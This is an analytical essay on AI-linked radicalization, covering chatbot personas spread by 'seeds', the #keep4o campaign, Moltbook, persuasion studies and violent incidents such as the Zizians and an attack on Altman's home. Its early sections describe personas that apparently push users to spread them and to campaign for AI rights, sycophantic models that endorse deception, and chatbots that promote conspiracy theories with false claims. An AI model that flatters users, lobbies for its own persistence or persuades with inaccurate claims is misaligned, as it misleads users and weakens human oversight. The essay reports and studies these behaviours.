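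A typical case began in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In May the user introduced the chatbot's persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long mystical manifesto. By June the user was working on a project with the persona. Some users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up similar personas, or "spores", which are files that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another model. Others founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. By July some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

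A few of the documents called for a successor to present civilization and set out steps toward it, which Lopez found silly and unrealistic. Appeals for AI rights were more common. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that this is because a persona lasts longer if it convinces people it deserves moral consideration, so talk of partnership should spread better than talk of replacement.

Lopez's search shows that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. She didn't publish a count of confirmed cases, and she couldn't find people who never posted about their persona. Even 2,000 cases would be about one in 95,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she assumed, but the true number could be far higher. She listed psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors. She had no comparison group, so these traits may only describe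 who posts on such forums. She also treated certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of a case, so it is less surprising that her cases shared symbols.

It isn't clear how much of this spread from user to user. Lopez thinks most users arrived at the main themes independently, since some were upset to find other people posting "their" insights. If so, their beliefs were similar mainly because they were all talking to the same model. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since cases surged soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 and became less common after the company withdrew the model in August.

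Lopez compares the harmful personas to parasites. One commenter said this was like describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls, without mentioning that those people believe the text is true. Someone who believes a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Lopez agreed that many users acted from altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbot had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance.

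*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, covers what the comparison with parasites would predict. In biology, a parasite that moves easily to new hosts can harm its current one and still spread. One possible prediction is therefore that personas that spread through public seeds do more harm than those that depend on one loyal user, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

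When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, thousands of users protested within hours. A student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, and the post got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days Altman promised to bring the model back.

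In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some did both, so only about a third did either. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights and consent. Lai concludes that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but people who already think in terms of rights may be quicker to describe an update as coercion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent other users.

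Lopez suggested that GPT-4o had itself inspired the campaign for its return, but users had lost something they liked, and that seems enough to explain the campaign. Lai's study covered what users posted in public, not what the chatbot had told them.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 190 million daily users, that would be 190,000 people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Asking a company to keep an old product on sale is not radical, and the campaigners mostly used posts and petitions. But the campaign shows how quickly private attachment to a chatbot can become organized public pressure.

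### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents are programs that use a language model to act without a person directing each step. Humans could watch but weren't supposed to post. Within days, agent accounts had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and moulting, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Musk said it was the "very early stages of the singularity". *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some humans appeared to be posing as bots.

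Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and a flaw let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to tell which agents were acting on their own and which were following a person's orders. The standard software activated an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person's orders would make the intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give more than 1.

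Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence. The first Crustafarian post, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, came from an irregular account, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an account that scored between 0.5 and 1. Li examined six themes that had attracted attention and could trace none of them to a clearly regular account.

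Timing is only a rough proxy for human involvement. A faulty server can make an agent's posting irregular, and a person can write a religion into an agent's instructions once and then let it post on a regular schedule. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But the paper contradicts itself about the result, stating in one place that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the regular ones did. It is safe to say that people played a large part in Moltbook's most alarming posts, but not to give a percentage.

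The agents also showed little sign of converting each other. About 91% of the posts and comments on Li's six themes were new posts rather than replies. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents hardly adapted to one another and that no shared points of reference lasted. Crustafarianism seems to have spread further among human readers than among the agents.

### Telling users what they want to hear

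In the second step of the loop, the chatbot agrees and elaborates. This step depends on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues tested five AI assistants in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) and found that they often gave up a correct answer when a user merely questioned it. People comparing two answers also tended to prefer the one that matched the user's views. Companies train models partly on such preferences, so they can unintentionally teach a model to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

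Newer models have the same problem. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving someone.

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's opinions on four political topics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased. This is probably the best evidence that repeated agreement between a person and a chatbot could strengthen a belief, though a short conversation in a study is very different from months of nightly chats.

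### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

Other researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds. In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments, which many people worry about, added less than one percentage point. Telling them to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

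*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

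Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiment didn't follow people who kept talking to the AI, so we don't know whether the effect would also fade in a user who returns to the same chatbot every night.

Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while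 the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So a chatbot might do more for a radical movement by getting sympathizers to act than by winning converts. The results may not extend to radical action, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and risks nothing, and the researchers paid everyone to take part in the conversation.

### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

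Talking to a chatbot can also weaken a false belief. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

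| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, then, true arguments had no clear advantage over false ones until the researchers asked the chatbot to be truthful. With the safeguards removed, however, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After the false claims were corrected, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The chatbot that argued against the theory also improved participants' mock social media posts a good deal, while the one that promoted it made little difference. That is mildly reassuring about the third step of the loop, in which people pass on what the chatbot told them. The newer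 GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Whether chatbots make people radical about AI

No study appears to have shown a chatbot moving people towards radical views on AI itself, such as the view that it should be banned, given rights or allowed to replace humanity. Lopez's cases come closest, but she couldn't compare those users with similar people who had never encountered a persona, and many of the users she described had gone looking for one.

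The persuasion experiments give some reason to think chatbots could spread extreme beliefs about AI. AI had a bigger lead over human persuaders among people who knew less about the issue, and many people know little about AI policy. But someone whose support for a ban rises from 50 to 63 on a scale has become only a moderate supporter of a radical demand, and may still firmly oppose breaking the law to achieve it. The researchers also told their chatbots which side to take, whereas companies usually train their assistants to sound harmless and even-handed about AI. An ordinary chatbot might therefore calm a frightened user as easily as alarm him.

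Researchers could test whether chatbots change users' beliefs about AI by randomly giving regular users one of three chatbots for several months. One would be an ordinary assistant, another would agree with whatever the user said about AI, and the third would present the best evidence against the user's views. The researchers would ask users for their views on AI bans, AI rights and breaking the law before the experiment, after it, and six months later. They couldn't ethically try to talk anybody into violence, so they would learn little about the most dangerous cases.

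## How small groups turn extreme

Friends who meet every week to talk about AI can reassure each other as steadily as an agreeable chatbot does, and they can also plan action together. Most such groups do nothing beyond petitions and protests. A few become more extreme than the people who started them, and researchers have described several ways this can happen.

### Talking with people who agree

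Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after talking together. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested for it in Colorado ("What Happened on Deliberation Day?", 2007). They divided about 60 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs into ten small groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action by employers, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Before and after the discussions, everyone privately rated the three proposals from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement).

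| Average rating | Boulder before | Boulder after | Colorado Springs before | Colorado Springs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate treaty | 9.19 | 9.44 | 5.13 | 2.97 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81 | 6.38 | 2.84 | 1.61 |
| Civil unions | 9.22 | 9.69 | 2.48 | 2.19 |

On every issue, each city's average view moved further from the other's. The gap on the climate treaty grew from 4.06 points to 6.47, mostly because people in Colorado Springs, who had started out nearly neutral, turned against it. Members of the same group also ended up with more similar views.

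Small groups can turn extreme without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose six friends each know three good reasons to stop AI and one good reason not to, and no two of them know the same reasons. If they share them all, each hears 15 new reasons for stopping and only five against. What they learn depends on who is in the room. People also become more confident when others agree with them, even if the others got the idea from the same podcast.

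The experiment was small and had no comparison group of people who thought about the questions alone. It also doesn't show that discussion always pushes people apart. James Fishkin and his colleagues run "deliberative polls", in which randomly chosen citizens with mixed views read balanced briefings and hold discussions led by a trained moderator. They have found no regular drift to extremes. So listening to people who disagree can partly protect a group. Ruth, the invented campaigner who still has dinner with her friend at Anthropic, gets some of this protection.

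### Status and loyalty

In a group that admires commitment, a member can gain standing by going a little further than the last person did, which is called outbidding. If everybody has been to a sit-in, a hunger strike stands out, and whoever wants to stand out after that has to do more. Members with doubts may keep quiet, or attack another doubter to prove they are sincere.

In "The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms" (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy had people taste wine or judge an academic text. Some participants went along with a majority opinion because of social pressure, then publicly criticized the one person who had disagreed with it. In a further experiment, such criticism made people look like true believers. A group could therefore punish someone for a doubt that most of its members privately share.

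The evidence that outbidding leads to violence is weaker. Political scientists mostly use the term for rival organizations that escalate to win supporters from each other. Michael Findley and Joseph Young compared many conflicts in "More Combatant Groups, More Terror?" (2012) and found little sign that more rival groups generally led to more terrorism.

Loyalty can also keep people in a group after they stop finding its arguments convincing. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues use the term "identity fusion" for a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. They measure it by asking people to choose from pictures in which a small circle (the self) and a large one (the group) overlap to different degrees. Fused people choose the one with the small circle completely inside the large one.

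Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011 for "Brothers in Arms" (2014). When asked which group they felt most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their own family, compared with 28% of those in supporting roles. A single survey can't show whether shared danger created the bond or men who already felt it volunteered for the front. Fusion also doesn't always lead to violence, since it might equally help someone go to jail for a peaceful blockade.

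### When the moderates leave

A group can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten members hold views that score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, where 10 is the most radical. Their mean is 5.5. If the three mildest members get tired of the arguments and leave, the mean rises to 7.

This can change what the group does. Suppose a blockade needs a majority and only members who score 7 or more support it. It would have lost by four votes to six before the others left, but now it wins by four to three. The member who scores 4 used to be close to the middle of the group and is now the mildest person in it. If she leaves too, the mean score rises to 7.5.

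In "Mechanisms of Political Radicalization" (2008), Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko described how a group can become more extreme as its less militant members leave. One of their examples was the Weather Underground, which grew out of Students for a Democratic Society, a large American student movement that broke up in 1969. A few hundred militants carried on as fights with the police and rival factions drove others away. In March 1970, three of them died in a New York townhouse when a bomb they were making exploded. Some of the militants had also become more extreme, so we can't tell from this history how much the departures mattered. To find out, researchers would have to question the same members repeatedly, including those who left.

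Radicals can also leave a group to form their own. UnHerd reported that Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. When they left, PauseAI presumably became slightly milder, and the two men gained a group in which their view was normal.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are the most violent group to come out of the circles that worry about AI, though most of what people say about them is still allegation. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a group of young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Authorities describe Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as "Ziz", as their apparent leader.

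LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area around 2016, hoping to work on the risk from AI. She attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills and had close ties to Yudkowsky's institute. She came to believe that both organizations were corrupt and mistreated transgender women. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others, all in robes and masks, for blocking the way into a retreat centre where the Center for Applied Rationality was meeting. By then many in the rationalist community, the loose network around LessWrong, were avoiding her, and some were warning others about her online.

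LaSota's followers became more isolated. Several lived with her on boats and later in trucks on a landlord's property in Vallejo, California, and some cut off their families. In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that she had fallen overboard. An obituary appeared, but she was alive.

Evan Ratliff's account in Wired (2025) describes LaSota's beliefs. She regarded the killing of animals as a moral catastrophe in which almost everyone was complicit. She taught that the two halves of a brain could be separate people, one good and one evil, or of different genders. She also took an idea from decision theory, which Yudkowsky and others had developed partly for AI, and applied it to ordinary life. If everyone knows that you will fight back against a threat whatever the consequences, nobody gains by threatening you, so you should never back down.

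That reasoning can work when the other side knows your policy and changes its plans because of it, but it fails badly against someone who has never heard of the policy. A landlord who wants his rent will go to court anyway, and the fight that the policy was supposed to prevent then harms both sides.

Reporters have linked the Zizians to six deaths. The table lists the deaths separately from what prosecutors allege, and is based mainly on The Independent and WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026).

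| Date and place | Who died | Allegation | Accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian, a member | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her | Two members, awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, a member, killed them with an accomplice | Michelle Zajko, who says she is innocent |
| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | A member killed him before he could testify about the 2022 attack | One member, facing a murder charge |
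| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut opened fire during a traffic stop, and agents shot back | Youngblut, who has pleaded not guilty |

If the allegations are true, the group killed four people. The other two people who died were members. Lind shot one, and border agents shot the other.

Prosecutors charged Zajko with her parents' murder only in June 2026. District Attorney Tanner Rouse admitted he had no "smoking gun" but said her part in the deaths was beyond any doubt, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. A jury may disagree. He cited shell casings that matched some from her backyard in Vermont, and a recording from outside the house in which someone says "Mom". Her parents had no other children. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist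 group, charged* (2026) adds that investigators say they found her list of mistakes, which included leaving the casings behind. They haven't found the gun and don't know who was with her.

The two sides in the Vermont case disagree about what led to the shooting. Agents had said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Youngblut's lawyer argued in July 2026 that they already knew the visa was valid, and that more than half an hour into the stop they decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling" (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). The lawyer's account wouldn't necessarily excuse anyone who fired first, but it makes a planned ambush less likely. Youngblut could face the death penalty. At her first hearing in more than a year, on 28 September 2026, the judge complained about how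 slowly the government was handing over its evidence (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

LaSota faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. The charge stems from February 2025, when police found her, Zajko and Daniel Blank living in box trucks on private land in Maryland. She will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). Andy Ngo of The Post Millennial, a partisan site openly hostile to the group, wrote in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that she has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors haven't charged her with any of the killings. Her lawyer had argued that she had already spent about as long in jail as she would if convicted. On 24 November a judge refused to release her, calling her a flight risk and a danger, according to Ngo's *Judge denies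 trans death cult leader’s release*. Both Maryland state cases against LaSota and Blank have been on hold, and Blank is free. Apparently no jury has yet convicted any member of a killing.

Beliefs about AI seem to have played little direct part in the violence. None of the four people the group allegedly killed worked on AI. Lind had been trying to evict tenants who had stopped paying rent, Zajko had fallen out with her parents over how she lived, and Maland had pulled over a car. The man charged with killing Lind later published an appeal to Yudkowsky from jail, but it was largely about the treatment of animals.

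AI mattered more at the beginning, when fear of superintelligence drew LaSota and others to the Bay Area. There they met and learned the decision theory behind their rule of never backing down. But thousands of people have read the same essays and hurt nobody, so the beliefs can't explain much by themselves. The group's isolation probably explains more, and the kind of loyalty Swann studies might too, though nobody has measured it in the Zizians. When a Maryland judge considered letting the three defendants prepare together, LaSota said, "I repudiate any notion of protecting me from our codefendants", and the other two agreed. Their stance could reflect fusion, or they may just think a joint defence is their best chance.

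### The Stop AI co-founder

Kirchner broke with Stop AI much faster, and the group responded very differently. According to a statement Stop AI published in November 2025, Kirchner asked another member that month for access to the group's money and assaulted him when he refused. The statement also said Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and The Atlantic later reported his words as "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me." The member he allegedly attacked feared that Kirchner would buy a weapon and use it on people who work for AI companies.

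Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the money, expelled him and told the police. Members met him later on the day of the assault. He accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done, and they concluded that he wasn't an immediate threat. But on the morning of Friday 21 November they found his home unlocked and no sign of him. They warned the AI companies and announced that he might be a danger to himself or others, but said they knew of no specific threat.

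OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that afternoon. Its security team said that someone previously associated with Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming employees. It advised staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo.

Nobody is known to have come to harm. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet was still covering Kirchner's disappearance, in an article titled *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (roughly, "A leader in the anti-AI resistance has disappeared and the activists are preparing for war") (קאהאן, 2026). The headline's claim that the activists were preparing for war is hard to reconcile with their decision to report one of their own founders to the police.

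Stop AI deserves credit for this. Its members had promised in advance to condemn anyone who turned violent, and they kept the promise even though doing so embarrassed them and helped OpenAI, the company they most wanted to shut down. They also said only what they knew. They misjudged how dangerous he was, but he had seemed sorry when they met him face to face, and most people would probably have made the same mistake.

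Unlike losing moderates, expelling an extreme member makes a group less extreme on average. If the member who scores 10 leaves the imaginary group of ten, the mean drops from 5.5 to 5. But expulsion also cuts him off from the friends who were most likely to notice a change in him or talk him out of something. A group that has to expel someone could ask a person he still trusts to stay in touch, if it is safe.

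### When the predicted date passes

Groups that expect a catastrophe by a certain date have to deal with the date passing without one. The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said beings from another planet had told her that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. The researchers and their assistants secretly joined her group.

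No saucer came. In the book's account, Martin announced before dawn that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Believers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance. They had given up jobs or possessions for the prophecy and couldn't easily admit that it was wrong, but persuading others could make them feel better about it. He expected believers to seek converts this way only if they had each other's support.

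Thomas Kelly's article "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'" (2025) challenges nearly all of this, using newly opened archives. Kelly found that the group had been trying hard to win converts before the date, and that it soon stopped doing so and broke up afterwards. Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken, posing as a believer, became a spiritual authority in the group, and he later admitted that he had "precipitated" its climactic events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were false.

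If Kelly is right, the study is useless as evidence that failed prophecies make people recruit harder. Someone might still defend part of it, because Martin kept her general outlook and spent the following decades passing on messages from other worlds to new followers. But keeping a general outlook is less surprising than claiming success after a predicted flood never came.

Other groups have responded to failed prophecies in different ways. In "Prophecy Fails Again" (1962), Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described about a hundred members of an American church who spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact but didn't try to convert anybody. The preacher William Miller led his followers to expect Christ's return on 22 October 1844. When it didn't happen, most of them drifted away, but a small remnant reinterpreted the date and founded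 what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

Failed predictions can leave behind a smaller group that looks more fanatical. Suppose 30 of a group's 100 members are certain and 70 are half-convinced. The prediction fails, and five of the certain members and 60 of the others leave. The certain ones now make up 25 of the 35 members, or 71%. Almost two-thirds of the group has left, but a visitor might conclude that the failure had strengthened the members' faith.

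Moving a date can be rational if the forecaster also becomes less confident, and people who forecast AGI have more evidence than Martin did. If someone thinks two views of AI are equally likely, a "fast" one under which AGI had an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a "slow" one under which it had a 10% chance, they should update when it doesn't arrive. The chance of that outcome was 20% under the fast view and 90% under the slow one, so the probability of the fast view should fall from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. People who pick a new date and stay just as confident haven't learned anything from the miss. They could avoid this by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from one.

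### Aum Shinrikyo

A prophet may also try to make a prediction come true. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued in *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) that Shoko Asahara did this. Asahara led Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had started as a yoga school in the 1980s, and foretold an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Asahara also seems to have had a more immediate reason for the attack, since he expected a police raid.

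Aum is a natural comparison for the Zizians because it recruited scientists and engineers, including a chemist who made its sarin and a heart surgeon who released some of it on a train. But Aum was far richer and bigger, with around 10,000 members in Japan, more than 1,000 of whom had given up their property and families to live in its communes.

Aum's closed structure made leaving dangerous. In early 1989 members killed Shuji Taguchi, a follower who wanted to leave, and that November they killed a lawyer who was helping families recover their relatives, along with his wife and baby son. Doubters had good reason to keep quiet, so Aum could have become more extreme even though many of them stayed.

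Secrecy also made Aum worse at building weapons. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study and found that Aum's leaders had given important technical jobs to people they trusted, who weren't always the best qualified. The sect sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 and infected nobody, partly because it used a harmless strain meant for vaccines.

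## From belief to violence

Aum's leaders could order a follower to kill, but most people with extreme views about AI have no leader who could give them such an order. Nearly all of them never hurt anyone, including many who say violence would be justified.

### Opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as separate. In "Understanding Political Radicalization" (2017), they picture each as a pyramid, with most people at the bottom and very few at the top.

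| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Attacks civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | Supports the cause but not violence | Campaigns lawfully |
| Bottom | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |

A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. If Ruth, the invented campaigner, blocks a gate, she reaches the upper middle of the action pyramid but stays in the lower middle of the opinion pyramid. Colin says that anything that stops the AI companies is justified, so he is higher than Ruth on the opinion pyramid, but he has only talked. The police would probably deal with Ruth first, although Colin's beliefs are more dangerous.

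People can skip steps on either pyramid. Someone may go straight from doing nothing to an attack, or join a violent group because a friend is in it and learn the ideology afterwards. Others want excitement, or revenge for something that happened to them.

In an earlier article, "Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists" (2014), McCauley and Moskalenko looked for what moves someone who acts alone. They compared US government studies of assassins and school attackers, who had often planned violence by themselves. Grievance, depression, a personal crisis and experience with weapons were common in both groups. They suggested that there are two types of lone terrorist: those who are isolated and mentally disturbed, and the "caring-compelled", who feel the suffering of strangers so strongly that they think they must personally do something about it.

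The caring type resembles the regretful attacker who would pass the fanaticism test because he hates nobody. But these profiles come from small numbers of people who had already attacked someone. Millions of people have a grievance, own a gun and go through a bad year without attacking anyone.

### What people hold against technology

Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* sorts grievances against technology into three kinds. Material grievances are about jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances are about a loss of meaning, because people feel that machines have taken over what made them human or left them with no control over their lives. Existential grievances are about threats to humanity, nature or civilization as a whole.

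One person can have all three grievances. An illustrator might lose her income to an image generator, feel that her skill no longer means anything, and then read that the same technology could kill her children. Each new grievance might make the others feel worse, although nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has built on Lubrano's scheme with a theory specific to AI. He thinks AI creates an accountability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no person can clearly be said to have decided on it. Suppose an AI system refuses a disabled man's claim for benefits. The engineers who designed the program months earlier had never heard of him, the official who sent the letter didn't make the decision, and the minister only approved a budget.

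Veilleux-Lepage argues that people in this position may turn their anger on any visible symbol of the system, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a local politician who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself. He also expects some of the danger to come from inside the industry, from workers displaced by automation and AI researchers who feel morally injured by their own work. Because almost anyone could have such a grievance, he expects violence to come increasingly from people outside any organized movement.

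He acknowledges that this is a framework, not a finding. He drew it from historical analogies, other social movements and a few early cases, and he hasn't tested it on representative data. He doesn't claim to predict how much violence there will be or when.

There are some reasons to doubt that people who can't find a culprit will look for a substitute. Large organizations were spreading responsibility around long before AI. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver explains that he takes orders from the bank, which takes orders from the East, and the farmer asks who they can shoot. He shoots nobody. A missing culprit can just as easily leave people baffled or resigned.

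There is also experimental evidence against the idea that the accountability gap redirects anger towards institutions. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies in which people read about a company that discriminated against women in hiring ("Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination", 2023). People felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. If the idea were right, one would expect them to blame the company more. But the participants were reading about strangers, and someone who has lost his own job or benefits may react differently.

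### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The table covers the main incidents from November 2025 to April 2026. It relies mostly on Lubrano, whose account appeared in May 2026 and reports arrests only in Rome and San Francisco.

| Date and place | What happened | Motive claimed or reported | Harm | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | Opposition to mass surveillance, border control and AI weapons used in Gaza | Damage to the site | An anarchist cell claimed it; no arrest reported |
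| January 2026, Berlin | Attack on power cables | Opposition to fossil fuels and to data centres' use of electricity | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The anarchist Vulkangruppe claimed it; no arrest reported |
| 3 April 2026, Rome | Police arrested the man behind Nature_Pilled | A return to pre-industrial life | None reported | Suspected of preparing acts of terrorism |
| 6 April 2026, Indianapolis | Someone fired 13 shots into a city councillor's home | A note read "No Data Centers" | Damage to the house; no injuries reported | No arrest reported |
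| 7 April 2026, Pisa and near Bourges | Fire attacks on a university's building site in Italy and on electrical facilities in France | Opposition to links between technology, research and war | No injuries reported | Anarchist cells claimed both; no arrest reported |
| 10 April 2026, San Francisco | A man threw a firebomb at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters | Fear that AI will cause human extinction | No injuries reported | Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, faces federal charges |

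If the attackers did what they claimed or what prosecutors allege, they had quite different aims. The Meudon cell objected to what it saw as technology serving the state and a "techno-elite". Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in extinction. The remedy most often proposed for that risk is a treaty under which governments would track every advanced chip and inspect data centres, which an anarchist who fears surveillance would presumably oppose.

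Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councillor, had supported a data centre in his district. Whoever shot at his house may have been angry about noise, electricity bills or land, none of which has much to do with superintelligence. The note is weak evidence, because anyone could have written it. Moving the data centre to the next county might have satisfied whoever left the note, but it would not have helped someone afraid of extinction.

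The federal complaint against Moreno-Gama alleges that he told OpenAI's security staff he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators also say he was carrying a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology bosses, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested over the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. As of spring 2026, no court had ruled on any of this.

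His case fits the existential grievance well but the accountability gap poorly. He allegedly feared a future catastrophe, and Altman is one of the few people who decide how fast OpenAI builds. Gibson, too, had openly supported the project that angered his attacker. In both cases the attacker could name a person who had made a choice. The accountability gap seems to better fit someone like the man who lost his benefits, but none of the attacks in the table came from a person known to have suffered that kind of harm.

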